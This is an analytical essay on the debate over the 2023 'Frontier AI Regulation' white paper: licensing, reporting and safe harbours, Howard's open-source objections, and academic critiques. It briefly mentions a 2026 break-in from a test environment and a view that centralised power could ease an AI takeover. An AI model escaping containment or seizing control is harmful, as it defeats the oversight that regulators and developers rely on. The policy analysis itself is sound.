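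In 2023 governments had little to turn into law, because few standards anywhere dealt specifically with the most advanced models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a general framework for managing AI risks, and the EU had asked two standards bodies to prepare technical standards for its AI Act. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that governments speed up work on standards by demanding better testing of the high-stakes AI systems they buy, paying for research and giving academics computing power. Governments could also develop test methods in fields such as defence and health care.

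The white paper left open how specific the legal requirements should be, a question that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes up. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol, while a principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies unsure whether they have complied.

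Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how companies interpreted them, governments would urgently hire people able to judge the results, and more rules would follow as good practice became clearer. The right mix of principles and rules varies by subject. Specific rules can already govern reporting, because regulators can list what a developer must disclose. Requirements for checking training data should stay general for now, because nobody understands all the dangers a dataset can create. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules written by in-house experts towards principles.

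This advice assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, but also that they can judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues address this tension by arguing that assessing a practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. That is plausible for cybersecurity, but less so for keeping a highly capable model under control, since developers themselves cannot yet show with confidence that they have done so.

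They also admit that the companies' incentives, which don't match the public interest, could be a reason to choose either approach. A company might interpret a vague principle to suit itself or game a precise rule.

### How would a regulator find out what is happening?

Regulators who don't understand an industry are likely to regulate the wrong things. Anderljung and colleagues describe four ways regulators could learn more. Developers could volunteer information about their models and how they built them. The law could make them report it, as the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes American companies disclose financial information every quarter. Regulators, or auditors acting for them, could check a company against an established framework for managing risk. The law could also protect employees who take safety-critical information to the authorities.

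None of these is enough alone. A report contains only what the company has noticed and written down. An auditor can check the report but may not know where to look. An employee may know about a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

The abstract also proposes registration, but "Frontier AI Regulation" never develops the idea. The section on visibility doesn't mention it, and elsewhere the word appears only in comparisons with other fields, such as companies that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and people who register because they hold dangerous pathogens. So it is unclear whether a developer would register itself, each model or each planned training run. In a January 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek added "model registration" to their list of measures, again without explaining it.

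Registration is milder than a licence because the developer has to tell the government what it is doing but doesn't have to wait for permission. It would also identify the developers the regulator needs to watch. Without it, a regulator with the power to demand documents might not know whom to ask for them.

Collecting sensitive information in one place creates a new target for thieves. Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators ask only for information they clearly need, limit how long they keep it, and show it to very few staff.

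*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supplied much of the missing detail on reporting. It divides the information by who should receive it. Four of its ten authors had also worked on the July 2023 paper.

| Subject of the report | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Design, compute and data for current and planned training runs; what people use the model for | Governments only |
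| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; evidence of dangerous capabilities; accidents and near misses | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse; security standards; internal reviews, including ones that didn't work | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to take part.

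Including near misses is important. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, so a collection limited to deployed systems would have excluded it.

Dividing the audience would also weaken the case for redactions like Anthropic's to METR's evidence, since a government office that can keep a secret would not pass the details to rivals. But the categories overlap. A new alignment technique is both a safety measure that other companies should copy and a commercial asset that its inventor would prefer to keep private. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and offer worked examples for cybersecurity and biology instead of a precise definition. They also leave open when a developer should report, which could be a fixed number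 of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability.

A company that must disclose every test result may test less thoroughly if disclosure exposes it to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting. They would combine this with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and with auditors to detect it. Legislators would have to draft the safe harbour narrowly, because a company that was also protected from liability for the accidents it reported would have less reason to prevent them. A safe harbour also wouldn't require companies to run tests, so a duty to report results needs to be accompanied by a duty to test.

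Without a law, companies could pay a deposit when they joined the reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as they reported in good faith. Rivals would receive some reports without the developer's name, although they might guess it from the kind of test described. Governments would normally see the name.

### From certificates to penalties

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes various ways to make companies follow the standards, and governments could use several together. On 20 July 2023 Shahar Avin, one of the paper's 24 authors, shared a draft diagram of how such measures might combine as AI advances and invited people to comment or make their own, according to CSER's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023).

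The mildest option is voluntary certification, in which an outside body checks that a company meets the standards. The certificate may help the company win customers. The authors expected this to be insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the leading models of 2023. They still thought it was useful preparation, because a later law would need the same assessors and methods.

A stricter option is to make the standards compulsory and give a supervisory authority the power to enforce them. It could demand information, inspect a company's premises and order audits, and companies might have to report serious accidents without being asked. When the authority found a breach, it could name the company publicly, as American and European financial supervisors do after insider trading, and impose fines.

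For the worst breaches, the authority could shut a company out of the market or seek heavier penalties. The SEC can already bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of publicly traded companies, and American law punishes some financial misconduct with prison. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives the extreme example of a company that has ignored the regulator's explicit instructions more than once and repeatedly released models that help cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars of extra damage.

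A licence requires a company to satisfy the regulator before it acts. Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to release a frontier model widely, and would keep that permission only while it complied with the safety standards.

### Why license development too?

A development licence would apply earlier, to the training of the model. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to consider one. Someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release. The line between development and deployment is also blurred, since companies commonly try a model on paid testers and their own staff before they sell it. Some companies may never sell the model itself, only products or inventions they create with it. A regulator that checked only public releases would miss all of these cases. The regulator would also learn about new technology sooner by supervising development.

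To get the licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that governments help smaller organisations with the costs so that these requirements would not shut out newcomers.

The point about internal use matters more now that companies use new models to help build later ones. A deployment licence would not cover a model that a company used only to improve its own research, and it would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in.

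An official who has to decide on a licence before training starts can examine only the company, including its security, staff and testing plans, because the model doesn't exist yet. A licence for the company might therefore make more sense than one for each training run. "Frontier AI Regulation" mentions in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity carrying it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's later proposal to regulate companies by how much they spend on AI rests on similar reasoning, though it doesn't require a licence.

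### Do the comparisons with other industries hold?

Businesses in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking generally have to get government approval before doing something dangerous, report to the government regularly, and follow safety rules. Licensing is therefore a common way to deal with danger, but whether it suits AI depends on the details.

Anderljung and colleagues compare a deployment licence to the approval of a new drug, which a company can sell only after proper testing. The comparison is weakest on testing, because a drug company tests its product against a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no particular use to test it against. Banking is a better comparison for a licence that depends on continued good behaviour, because European supervisors can revoke a bank's authorisation under certain conditions.

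"Frontier AI Regulation" compares development licences to the rules for experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can fly them and operate under restrictions. The comparison supports requiring permission for some research, because even a research flight can kill people on the ground. Officials can limit that danger by keeping test flights away from towns. The equivalent for AI is a closed computing environment, but OpenAI's closed environment failed in July 2026.

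The other comparison is with dangerous pathogens. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them and accept inspections. They must also assess the risk that the wrong people will get access. Model weights are similar in that a thief can do harm with a stolen copy. But the government lists a pathogen because it already knows the pathogen is dangerous, and it doesn't know this about a model that nobody has trained. These rules would therefore suit a finished model that had failed its safety tests much better than a plan to train one.

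In their Lawfare article, Anderljung and Korinek use aviation to make a different argument, that governments should regulate development, deployment and use together. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each new type of aircraft, but there are also rules on who can fly it, how to maintain it, where it can land and how passengers must behave. This is their most convincing comparison, partly because each rule has to achieve less when there are several.

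### How far did the authors endorse licensing?

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They did not think the systems of 2023 met these conditions, and feared that licences would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Licensing "may become warranted", they wrote, if later models could pose threats to public safety above a high threshold of severity. They were even more tentative about development licences, which "may be a useful complement".

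"Frontier AI Regulation" also said that before governments used their strongest powers, they should have good tests, a process for updating the requirements, and regulators with enough expertise to stand up to the industry. It warned that hasty rules might lock immature practices into law or slow down safety research itself. It also raised the concern that politicians or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to decide who may build frontier models, but it did not work out what checks would prevent this.

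The public seems to have been less cautious about licensing. "Frontier AI Regulation" cites an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and another survey in which 70% did. Four days after the paper came out, the summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager still listed as open questions whether licensing was already warranted and feasible and, if not, how governments should prepare for it.

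The paper does not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met, or on what evidence. A government that disliked licensing could therefore keep saying that they had not been met.

On the other hand, "Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier model in a way that largely ensures the second condition is met. The definition is meant to cover only models whose harm later remedies could not repair, and a system that relies on punishing companies after a disaster is almost by definition inadequate for these. A regulator who accepted that a model met the definition would therefore have accepted much of the argument for licensing it. The authors never draw this conclusion, perhaps because some of the 24 would have rejected it.

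### Was the proposal too weak?

One reader, whose complaint drew online replies from co-authors Bullock and Anderljung, thought the paper backed licensing only half-heartedly and especially disliked its passage on penalties. The reader argued that a company that ignored a regulator's repeated instructions might kill everyone, so the law must prevent even one breach, which fines and bad publicity could not do. In the reader's view, government auditors would have to oversee training runs and stop any that broke the rules.

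Bullock agreed with the general point but disputed some of the details. He pointed out that the paper raises government oversight of development in its discussion of licensing, though he agreed that it doesn't stress the point. He knew of no way to guarantee perfect compliance, and didn't think that current models or those of the very near future required it. The aim was to set up an ordinary regulatory process before models became capable enough to kill everyone. He granted that naming and shaming was not a severe punishment, but thought it might affect the leading AI companies more than people assumed.

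The reader still objected that "Frontier AI Regulation" presents oversight of development as a way for regulators to learn, and doesn't mention its more direct use, catching a company breaking the rules and taking away its licence in the middle of a training run. This is a fair description of the passage on development licences, though the paper discusses revoking licences elsewhere.

Anderljung, with his preference for "more intense versions" of the paper's measures, was closer to the reader's view.

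The objection is right about the most dangerous models but overstated for penalties in general. If the law requires a company to test a model and the company skips the test, the authority can fine it or order it to stop before anyone is hurt. Penalties fail when the breach and the disaster are the same event. For example, if poor security lets a hostile government steal the weights of a model that can design pandemic pathogens, no fine will get them back. A licence that requires good security before training starts offers more protection, but Bullock's point implies that it can't guarantee the security will hold.

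### From reporting to the power to act

By January 2024, American developers were due to report to the government on their largest models under an executive order that President Biden had signed in October. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed this but said it was unclear what the government could do if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a model with very dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards. The President has emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and the Department of Energy can restrict the spread of capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, but none of these powers was designed for such a case.

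They therefore went further than the white paper. A new federal body, perhaps inside the Department of Commerce, would probably lead the work. It might have the power to license deployment and possibly development. They also wanted courts to be able to hold companies liable for reckless decisions to deploy a model, and thought this would probably require new legislation.

Anderljung and Korinek suggested that developers of the riskiest systems might have to submit a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose unacceptable risks. Under the deployment licence in the July 2023 paper, a developer would show that it had followed specified standards. With a safety case, it would have to show that the system was safe enough, even if it had followed every existing standard. This is an advantage while the standards are immature. It also puts the burden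 of proof on the developer, which knows far more about the model than the regulator.

In July 2024 Schuett and colleagues expected governments to need a combination of enforcement measures, but did not say which ones. Some of the measures they list, such as licences, safety cases and compulsory insurance, apply in advance, while others, such as fines, lawsuits and product withdrawals, follow a breach. They were more definite about staffing, because a safety case is of little use unless someone in the government can find its flaws. They thought it might even make sense to station some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

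## What did open-source advocates object to?

Open-source advocates mainly objected that rules on frontier models would concentrate power. Howard (2023) argued this at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on 10 July, four days after the paper came out. He allowed that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If it never does, he wrote, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might shelter a few companies from competition, but "we can live with it". If it does, he thought the rules could help to destroy the society they were meant to protect.

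The essay began as a red-team review, an exercise borrowed from computer security in which someone looks for everything that could go wrong with a plan. Howard thought policy proposals probably needed such reviews too. Leung and Anderljung agreed to one and gave him drafts of the paper. Yonadav Shavit, another of the 24 authors, helped him strengthen the case against it. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave feedback on both the paper and the essay. After the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which included new duties for developers of foundation models, Howard widened the review to cover any regulation of model development. He says he discussed the issues with more than 70 experts.

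### Why would safety rules make society less safe?

Howard argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Just as nobody can make a computer that sends ordinary emails but can't send a blackmail threat, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the model itself away from the public. People get a restricted service instead, such as the chatbot through which OpenAI offered GPT-4.

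The developer's own staff still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings, change its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Howard thought groups with this access could become more powerful than any state, and that governments would know less about the technology than the companies they were trying to regulate.

Everyone else who wants money or power now needs a full copy of a model. Weights are only numbers, so thieves who bribe or blackmail someone with access can copy them at almost no cost. Richer organisations can train their own models. Howard put the cost at about $100 million, and thought hundreds of companies could still afford more than ten times that. Ambitious people who can do neither will look for jobs at the companies that have the models, or in the government departments that decide who may build them.

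Howard argues that limiting access to computing power wouldn't stop this, because people can pool their machines over the internet. Volunteers had already done so for scientific projects such as SETI@home, and gamers owned more of the relevant chips than AI developers were using. A government that wanted to prevent unlicensed training would therefore have to monitor the chips in private computers. Howard quotes Shavit's own research on monitoring chips, in which Shavit calls policing people's personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard concludes that the kind of compliance the paper proposes would require "bombing data centers and global surveillance of all computers". The mention of bombing refers to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for airstrikes on unauthorised data centres.

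The essay's title comes from a historical comparison. Howard argues that societies once kept dangerous tools such as education and power for an elite, and that they improved during the Enlightenment by trusting everyone else with these tools. He says restricting AI to a few companies would reverse this progress.

### What did he want instead?

Howard would regulate the use of AI, mainly through liability. Someone who does harm with a general-purpose tool is liable for it, and the toolmaker usually isn't unless it was negligent. He would also require developers to disclose how they built their models and what data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first.

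He also wanted to protect infrastructure. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing every such printer would be hard, but easier and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He thought AI would help, because an AI able to attack a weak point should also be able to find it for defenders. Finally, he wanted governments to support open models and to take their time. He cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That forecast looks very overconfident in 2026, when OpenAI's leaders are proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

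Anderljung and colleagues agree with some of this. They want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and they welcome other efforts to harden society against misuse, though the paper doesn't cover these. They also build on the kinds of model documentation that Howard recommends. They disagree with him about whether such measures are enough without rules on development.

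Howard complains, with some justification, that "Frontier AI Regulation" says sector rules will "likely" miss some of the severe risks without properly studying that alternative. His own alternative has gaps too. Liability does little to deter a terrorist, or to compensate victims if the culprit has no money. Knowing where a weak point is also doesn't repair it, which matters if attackers need a week to exploit it and defenders need a year to fix it.

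### Did the authors propose what he attacked?

Howard reads the paper as an attempt to guarantee that models are safe, which he rightly calls impossible. "Frontier AI Regulation" does say in its summary that government must "ensure" that companies harness frontier models in the public interest, but the standards it proposes are about lowering risk. A company could release a model once it had reduced the danger far enough, which is a judgement about probabilities and doesn't require a guarantee.

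The proposed frontier rules would not limit the release of a model that was extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk, and Anderljung and colleagues reserve licensing for the riskiest activities. They believe that "open-sourcing AI models can be an important public good". Open release makes advanced AI cheaper, and it lets academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, which helps the public hold developers to account.

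In July 2023 the public already had only restricted access to the leading models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had chosen not to release the weights of GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Licensing might have stopped open developers from catching up and so prolonged the existing imbalance that Howard describes. This argument seems stronger now than it was then. By Howard's account, the best open models of 2023 matched only the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones, whereas those of 2026 are a few months behind the frontier. An enforceable rule against releasing such models would have taken a great deal of access away from people who have used it harmlessly.

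Howard argues that trying to control models is pointless because they spread, whereas "Frontier AI Regulation" treats the same fact as a reason for developers to slow the spread. His account also seems inconsistent. If hundreds of companies can train a frontier model and thieves can copy one, a handful of firms do not have a monopoly. His own list of the "haves" includes governments, organised crime and people who persuade a friend to give them a copy. The more coherent version of his fear is that the rules would bind law-abiding people and leave everyone else with full access. That is a serious worry for a university lab or a small company, but it differs from the fear that a few firms would become more powerful than states.

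Of Howard's claims, the one about surveillance fits the paper worst. He concedes in a footnote that "Frontier AI Regulation" doesn't discuss monitoring chips. It discusses reports, audits, fines and licences, and accepts that governments might do better to regulate use if millions of people could afford to build frontier models. Among its authors, Anderljung came closest to proposing surveillance when he suggested, in an online reply to a reader, that cloud companies check customers who buy a lot of compute. Howard would point out that this check would miss a network of gamers pooling their computers. But the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so a regulator could have found most of the important developers without monitoring people's home computers.

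Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He could still argue this after the Hugging Face break-in if testing a model counts as using it. But then regulating use would mean supervising what companies do with models before release, which is much of what "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed.

Howard's criticism of "Frontier AI Regulation" over consultation was unfair. He contrasted the paper with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier report whose lead author, Miles Brundage, was also one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors. Howard admired the earlier report's humility, since it recommended working with more kinds of experts and learning from computer security. But "Frontier AI Regulation" also asks for ethicists, academics and consumer representatives to help write the standards, and it ends with several pages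 of doubts about its own proposals.

### Did they overlook the concentration of power?

Howard calls unequal access to the full model a "huge, gaping problem" that the paper fails to address, and adds that he had never seen anyone mention it. The final version lists the centralisation of power in licensed companies among the proposal's possible harms, along with abuse of government powers and regulatory capture. It also suggests ways to limit capture, such as making former regulators wait before they take jobs at companies they regulated. Howard worked from drafts, and the authors kept revising until November 2023, so he may not have had the final wording.

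"Frontier AI Regulation" treats centralisation mainly as a competition problem. It says the state would need powers to stop abuses of market dominance and should support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI. A competition authority can stop a company from overcharging customers or shutting out rivals, but it is much less clear what it could do about a company that obeys every rule and whose staff have a far more capable model than anyone outside. Howard was worried about the second case, and he was right that the paper has no real answer to it, though it does acknowledge the danger of centralisation.

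### Could an open model ever meet the standards?

His best point is that the proposed standards are incompatible with the open release of frontier models. A company that keeps its model's weights private also keeps its safeguards in place, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model for any purpose. An open model can therefore never offer the same assurance as an identical closed one, however carefully its developer behaved.

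Anderljung and colleagues accept this. They want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example "by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". "Until" suggests a temporary restriction, and for a particular model it may be one. A year of monitoring might reveal nothing alarming, society's defences might improve, or other tools might make the model's abilities commonplace. By then, though, the model would no longer be at the frontier, and if each new generation had dangerous or uncertain abilities, open developers would always be releasing the previous one.

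"Frontier AI Regulation" draws a comparison with security researchers, who keep a flaw secret only until the program's maker has repaired it. There may be no equivalent repair for a model that helps people design pathogens, because the weak point is in the world and not in the model. Howard draws the opposite lesson from the same field, where experts distrust "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection. That principle is consistent with keeping a flaw secret briefly while the maker repairs it, but not with keeping it secret indefinitely.

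The authors could reply that a permanent delay is worthwhile because it always gives defenders some warning. That may well be right, but the delay would still be a large and lasting restriction on open development, and they should have said so plainly.

### Is AI more like a vote or a bomb?

GovAI brought the two sides together at a webinar in July 2023. According to GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, O'Keefe and Anderljung summarised the paper, then Howard and Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, commented on it. Solaiman had previously given feedback on the paper.

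O'Keefe later described an exchange with Howard in the comments on *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (richard_ngo, 2025), a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He and his colleagues had asked Howard whether he would still favour open release if an AI system turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like voting. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this belief reasonable, but objected that it left open what the policy should be if Howard was wrong.

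Howard's essay is weakest where it argues that most people are not "Bad Guys", so if everyone has powerful AI, the many will find and counter the threats posed by the few. This is plausible for software, where thousands of people can look for flaws and each repair protects every user, but much less so for a weapon that one person can use once to kill a million people. Outnumbering the attackers doesn't help in that case unless the defenders already have a way to stop the weapon.

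Another commenter on the talk, Sharmake, thought the disagreement depended largely on biology. If AI can help ordinary people make biological weapons, and attackers have a big natural advantage, then giving everyone powerful AI is nothing like giving everyone an education. Sharmake relied on biosecurity experts for the view that attackers do have that advantage. "Frontier AI Regulation" left the general question of attack and defence open. That question is a better way to frame the dispute than trust in the public against trust in elites, because researchers can study it one kind of weapon at a time.

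The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies more bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government concludes about it. He complains that some advocates accuse a bill of "killing open source" even when it imposes no duties on open models and expensive ones on closed models.

His logic works against anyone who would never limit open release. It works less well against Howard, who would deal with catastrophic risks by other means, such as securing DNA printers. Howard would have to show that those other means would be enough in the worst cases, and his essay doesn't try to.

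### How widely did others share the objection?

In July 2023, the economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay in a post titled *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* and urged readers not to forget "these basic truths". In October, a much larger group backed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. The signatories include Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

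They accept that criminals can abuse open models, but say the same is true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They call it naive or even dangerous to believe that "tight and proprietary control" is the only protection against society-wide harm. They also warn that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power. Howard makes a similar point, although his name isn't among the 82 that Mozilla displays most prominently.

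The statement is weak evidence of opposition to the July paper, which it doesn't mention. Anderljung and colleagues never claimed that proprietary control was the only way to prevent harm, and the signatories say they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open models. Someone could sign the statement and still want to require a licence for a model that can design a pandemic pathogen. The statement does show that many respected people outside the big closed AI companies saw openness as a safety measure.

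Some open-source advocates also had money at stake. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face built their businesses or reputations partly on open models, just as OpenAI profited from a closed one. Howard points out that many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Any suspicion based on commercial interest should therefore apply to both sides.

Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* separates two meanings of safety that the earlier statement runs together. The first is whether developers have the tools to make their applications safe. The 30 signatories, who include Claudia Goldin and David Autor, think open models generally help with this. The second is whether malicious people can misuse AI, and on this the signatories say only that there is vigorous debate. The July paper is about the second kind of safety, so these economists support open models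 without rejecting the paper's main concern.

Advocates then took the objection to lawmakers. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). That August Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open-model research group EleutherAI commented on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. Mozilla (2024) warned that the bill could seriously harm the open-source ecosystem.

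### How much danger do open models add?

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of existing tools. For example, an open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a closed chatbot or a competent fraudster. The marginal risk here is the number of additional people who lose money because the open model exists, which could be far smaller than the number of fraudulent emails the model writes.

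"Frontier AI Regulation", on which Bommasani had given feedback, already applied the same principle in its standard for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. Both groups would therefore ask much the same question about an open model, but they could answer it differently because it leaves two things unsettled.

One point of disagreement is who has to produce the evidence. "Frontier AI Regulation" puts this burden on the developer, who must assess a model before releasing it. A critic of restrictions would more naturally ask the government to show that open models add risk before it limits them. Mozilla, in announcing its March 2024 letter, objected to arguments based on "unknown unknown" risks. The paper's first premise, that models may have dangerous abilities nobody has found, is such an argument. A test that finds no added risk is reassuring but could be wrong, and a developer can't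 take back published weights. But no test can rule out an undiscovered danger, so a government that demanded certainty would never allow an open release.

The risk added by an open release also depends on what is already available. By 2026 anyone can download a capable Chinese model, so an equally capable American one adds little risk. Most of the added risk comes from whichever developer first releases a model with a new dangerous skill, and later developers can all truthfully say that they made little difference. Limits on open release therefore achieve the most when they cover the developer furthest ahead, and very little when that developer is in another country and ignores them.

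The results so far fall between the two sides' expectations. Open models have added some risk, but not yet on the scale the paper was written to prevent. Britain's cyber-defence agency attributed part of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 to cheap open models, but found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses.

### Did the paper polarise the debate?

The talk that prompted O'Keefe's recollection was a sign that some of Howard's concerns had reached people who work on AI safety. In it, Richard Ngo, whom the paper thanks for feedback, warned that the AI safety movement could do large-scale harm, as he believes environmentalists did by blocking nuclear power. He said that stopping open release might hold back research into how models work, and that centralising power over AI might make it easier for an AI to take over.

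On 29 March 2025 a commenter called JWS wrote that AI safety advocates had failed to appreciate the open-source side's fear of concentrated power, and that this had caused "completely unnecessary polarisation". Three days later someone using the name "Cullen" replied as a lead author of the paper. This must be Cullen O'Keefe, the only author with that first name.

O'Keefe said that the paper acknowledged each of Howard's major points on a single page, and that Howard had escalated the dispute by comparing its authors to panicking elites and opponents of the Enlightenment. He still thought Howard's essay had done good by making people consider the tradeoffs, and said he often cites it. He thought Howard was angry because he found licensing AI development morally outrageous, and that no amount of politeness would have changed that.

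JWS answered that the concentration of power was the whole issue for Howard, so one page on it was never going to satisfy him. After skimming the webinar recording again, JWS found Howard more persuasive than in 2023 and the authors less persuasive. JWS also doubted that Howard had aimed the comparison with panicking elites at the authors personally.

O'Keefe is more persuasive about tone. In a passage defending open access to AI, Howard writes of elites who wrongly assume that they must control ordinary people. It is hard to see whom he meant other than the paper's authors, since he says elsewhere that the paper's approach could undo centuries of political development. But O'Keefe conceded the more important point on 4 April, when he wrote that the paper should have discussed centralisation more. He added that the authors did care about it, since his own first major publication in the field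 was about the risk of excessively centralised power from advanced AI.

He also defended writing a one-sided proposal, arguing that if researchers begin from a compromise, nobody hears the full case for anything and policy drifts towards whoever refuses to compromise. This is a good defence of an ordinary academic paper, but it is less convincing for one whose authors valued it largely because people from many organisations had agreed on it. They had already compromised with one another, and a committed open-source developer among the 24 might have forced them to address Howard's objection before publishing.

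It is unclear from the exchange whether the paper polarised anyone. O'Keefe was defending his own work, Howard took no part, and JWS saw later events, including the fight over SB 1047, as part of the same backlash. Relations in July 2023 seem to have been fairly good, since Howard thanks three of the paper's authors in his essay for their help.

### Where do the two sides stand in 2026?

The argument about open weights was still going on in mid-2026, when supporters of open models published a letter that Anthropic, a leading developer of closed models, did not sign. Three days later the company replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison recounts on his weblog. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his warnings about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

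Howard still worries most about who can use the best model. In June 2026, in posts quoted by Willison (2026), he criticised Anthropic for letting its own staff use its top model for frontier AI research while, by his account, saying it would sabotage others who tried. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should make sure it can't use that model itself, because otherwise the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows. He doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather let as many people as possible use AI to improve AI.

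Howard described the problem of companies keeping models for themselves in 2023, and it has become more pressing as companies use their models to build better ones. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives the same problem as one reason for considering development licences, since a rule that applies only at release would miss these models. Howard would give more people access to them, while the paper would have a regulator watch the companies that hold them.

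## What did academics object to?

Academic critics doubted that governments could make licensing work, and feared that it would entrench the leading companies. Some also asked who had decided what "AI safety" meant. Few were responding specifically to Anderljung and colleagues. Altman's call for a licensing agency was already public, and by September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had their own licensing framework.

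People outside universities had doubts too. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, "came in as a skeptic" when he interviewed Anderljung and Korinek about why advanced models might need oversight.

### Could a government carry it out?

The most direct academic reply came from Stanford in late 2023. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues set out the white paper's case for deployment and development licences and explain why they doubt that licensing would work. They attribute the proposal to "OpenAI researchers", but most of the white paper's 24 authors were not OpenAI researchers. The error is odd because Rishi Bommasani, one of the essay's 11 authors, had given feedback on the white paper.

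Some academics asked whether obeying a rule would reduce the harm it targets at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone could obey or enforce it. The necessary methods may not exist, or the government may lack the staff for enforcement. A rule can also achieve one goal at the expense of another. For example, a company that deletes data on people's race to protect their privacy will find it harder to check whether its hiring software treats people of different races fairly.

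Guha and colleagues' main example of a badly aimed rule concerns biological weapons. In 2023, non-scientist students at MIT spent an hour with chatbots and reported that the answers could help someone cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They conclude that restricting language models might achieve little, and that governments could do more by investigating laboratories that don't screen DNA orders.

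This tells against panic over the chatbots of 2023, but the white paper is about what later models might add.

Guha and colleagues then examine four kinds of regulation. Public disclosure is the easiest to agree on. People who disagree about banning police use of facial recognition may still agree that the police should reveal when they use it. But some disclosure rules require information that nobody has, such as a reliable explanation of why a large model gave a particular answer. Checking the disclosures also takes work. In 2020 an executive order told American agencies to list their uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI.

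Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the white paper, joined Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023 to propose a national registry of large models. Their proposal supplied some of the detail about registration that the white paper lacked. Developers would tell the government about a model's size, design and training, and nobody could operate an unregistered model. The Stanford essay, which Cuéllar also co-wrote, is more doubtful about registration, warning that a registry could miss small models that become dangerous and fill up with harmless ones. Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models.

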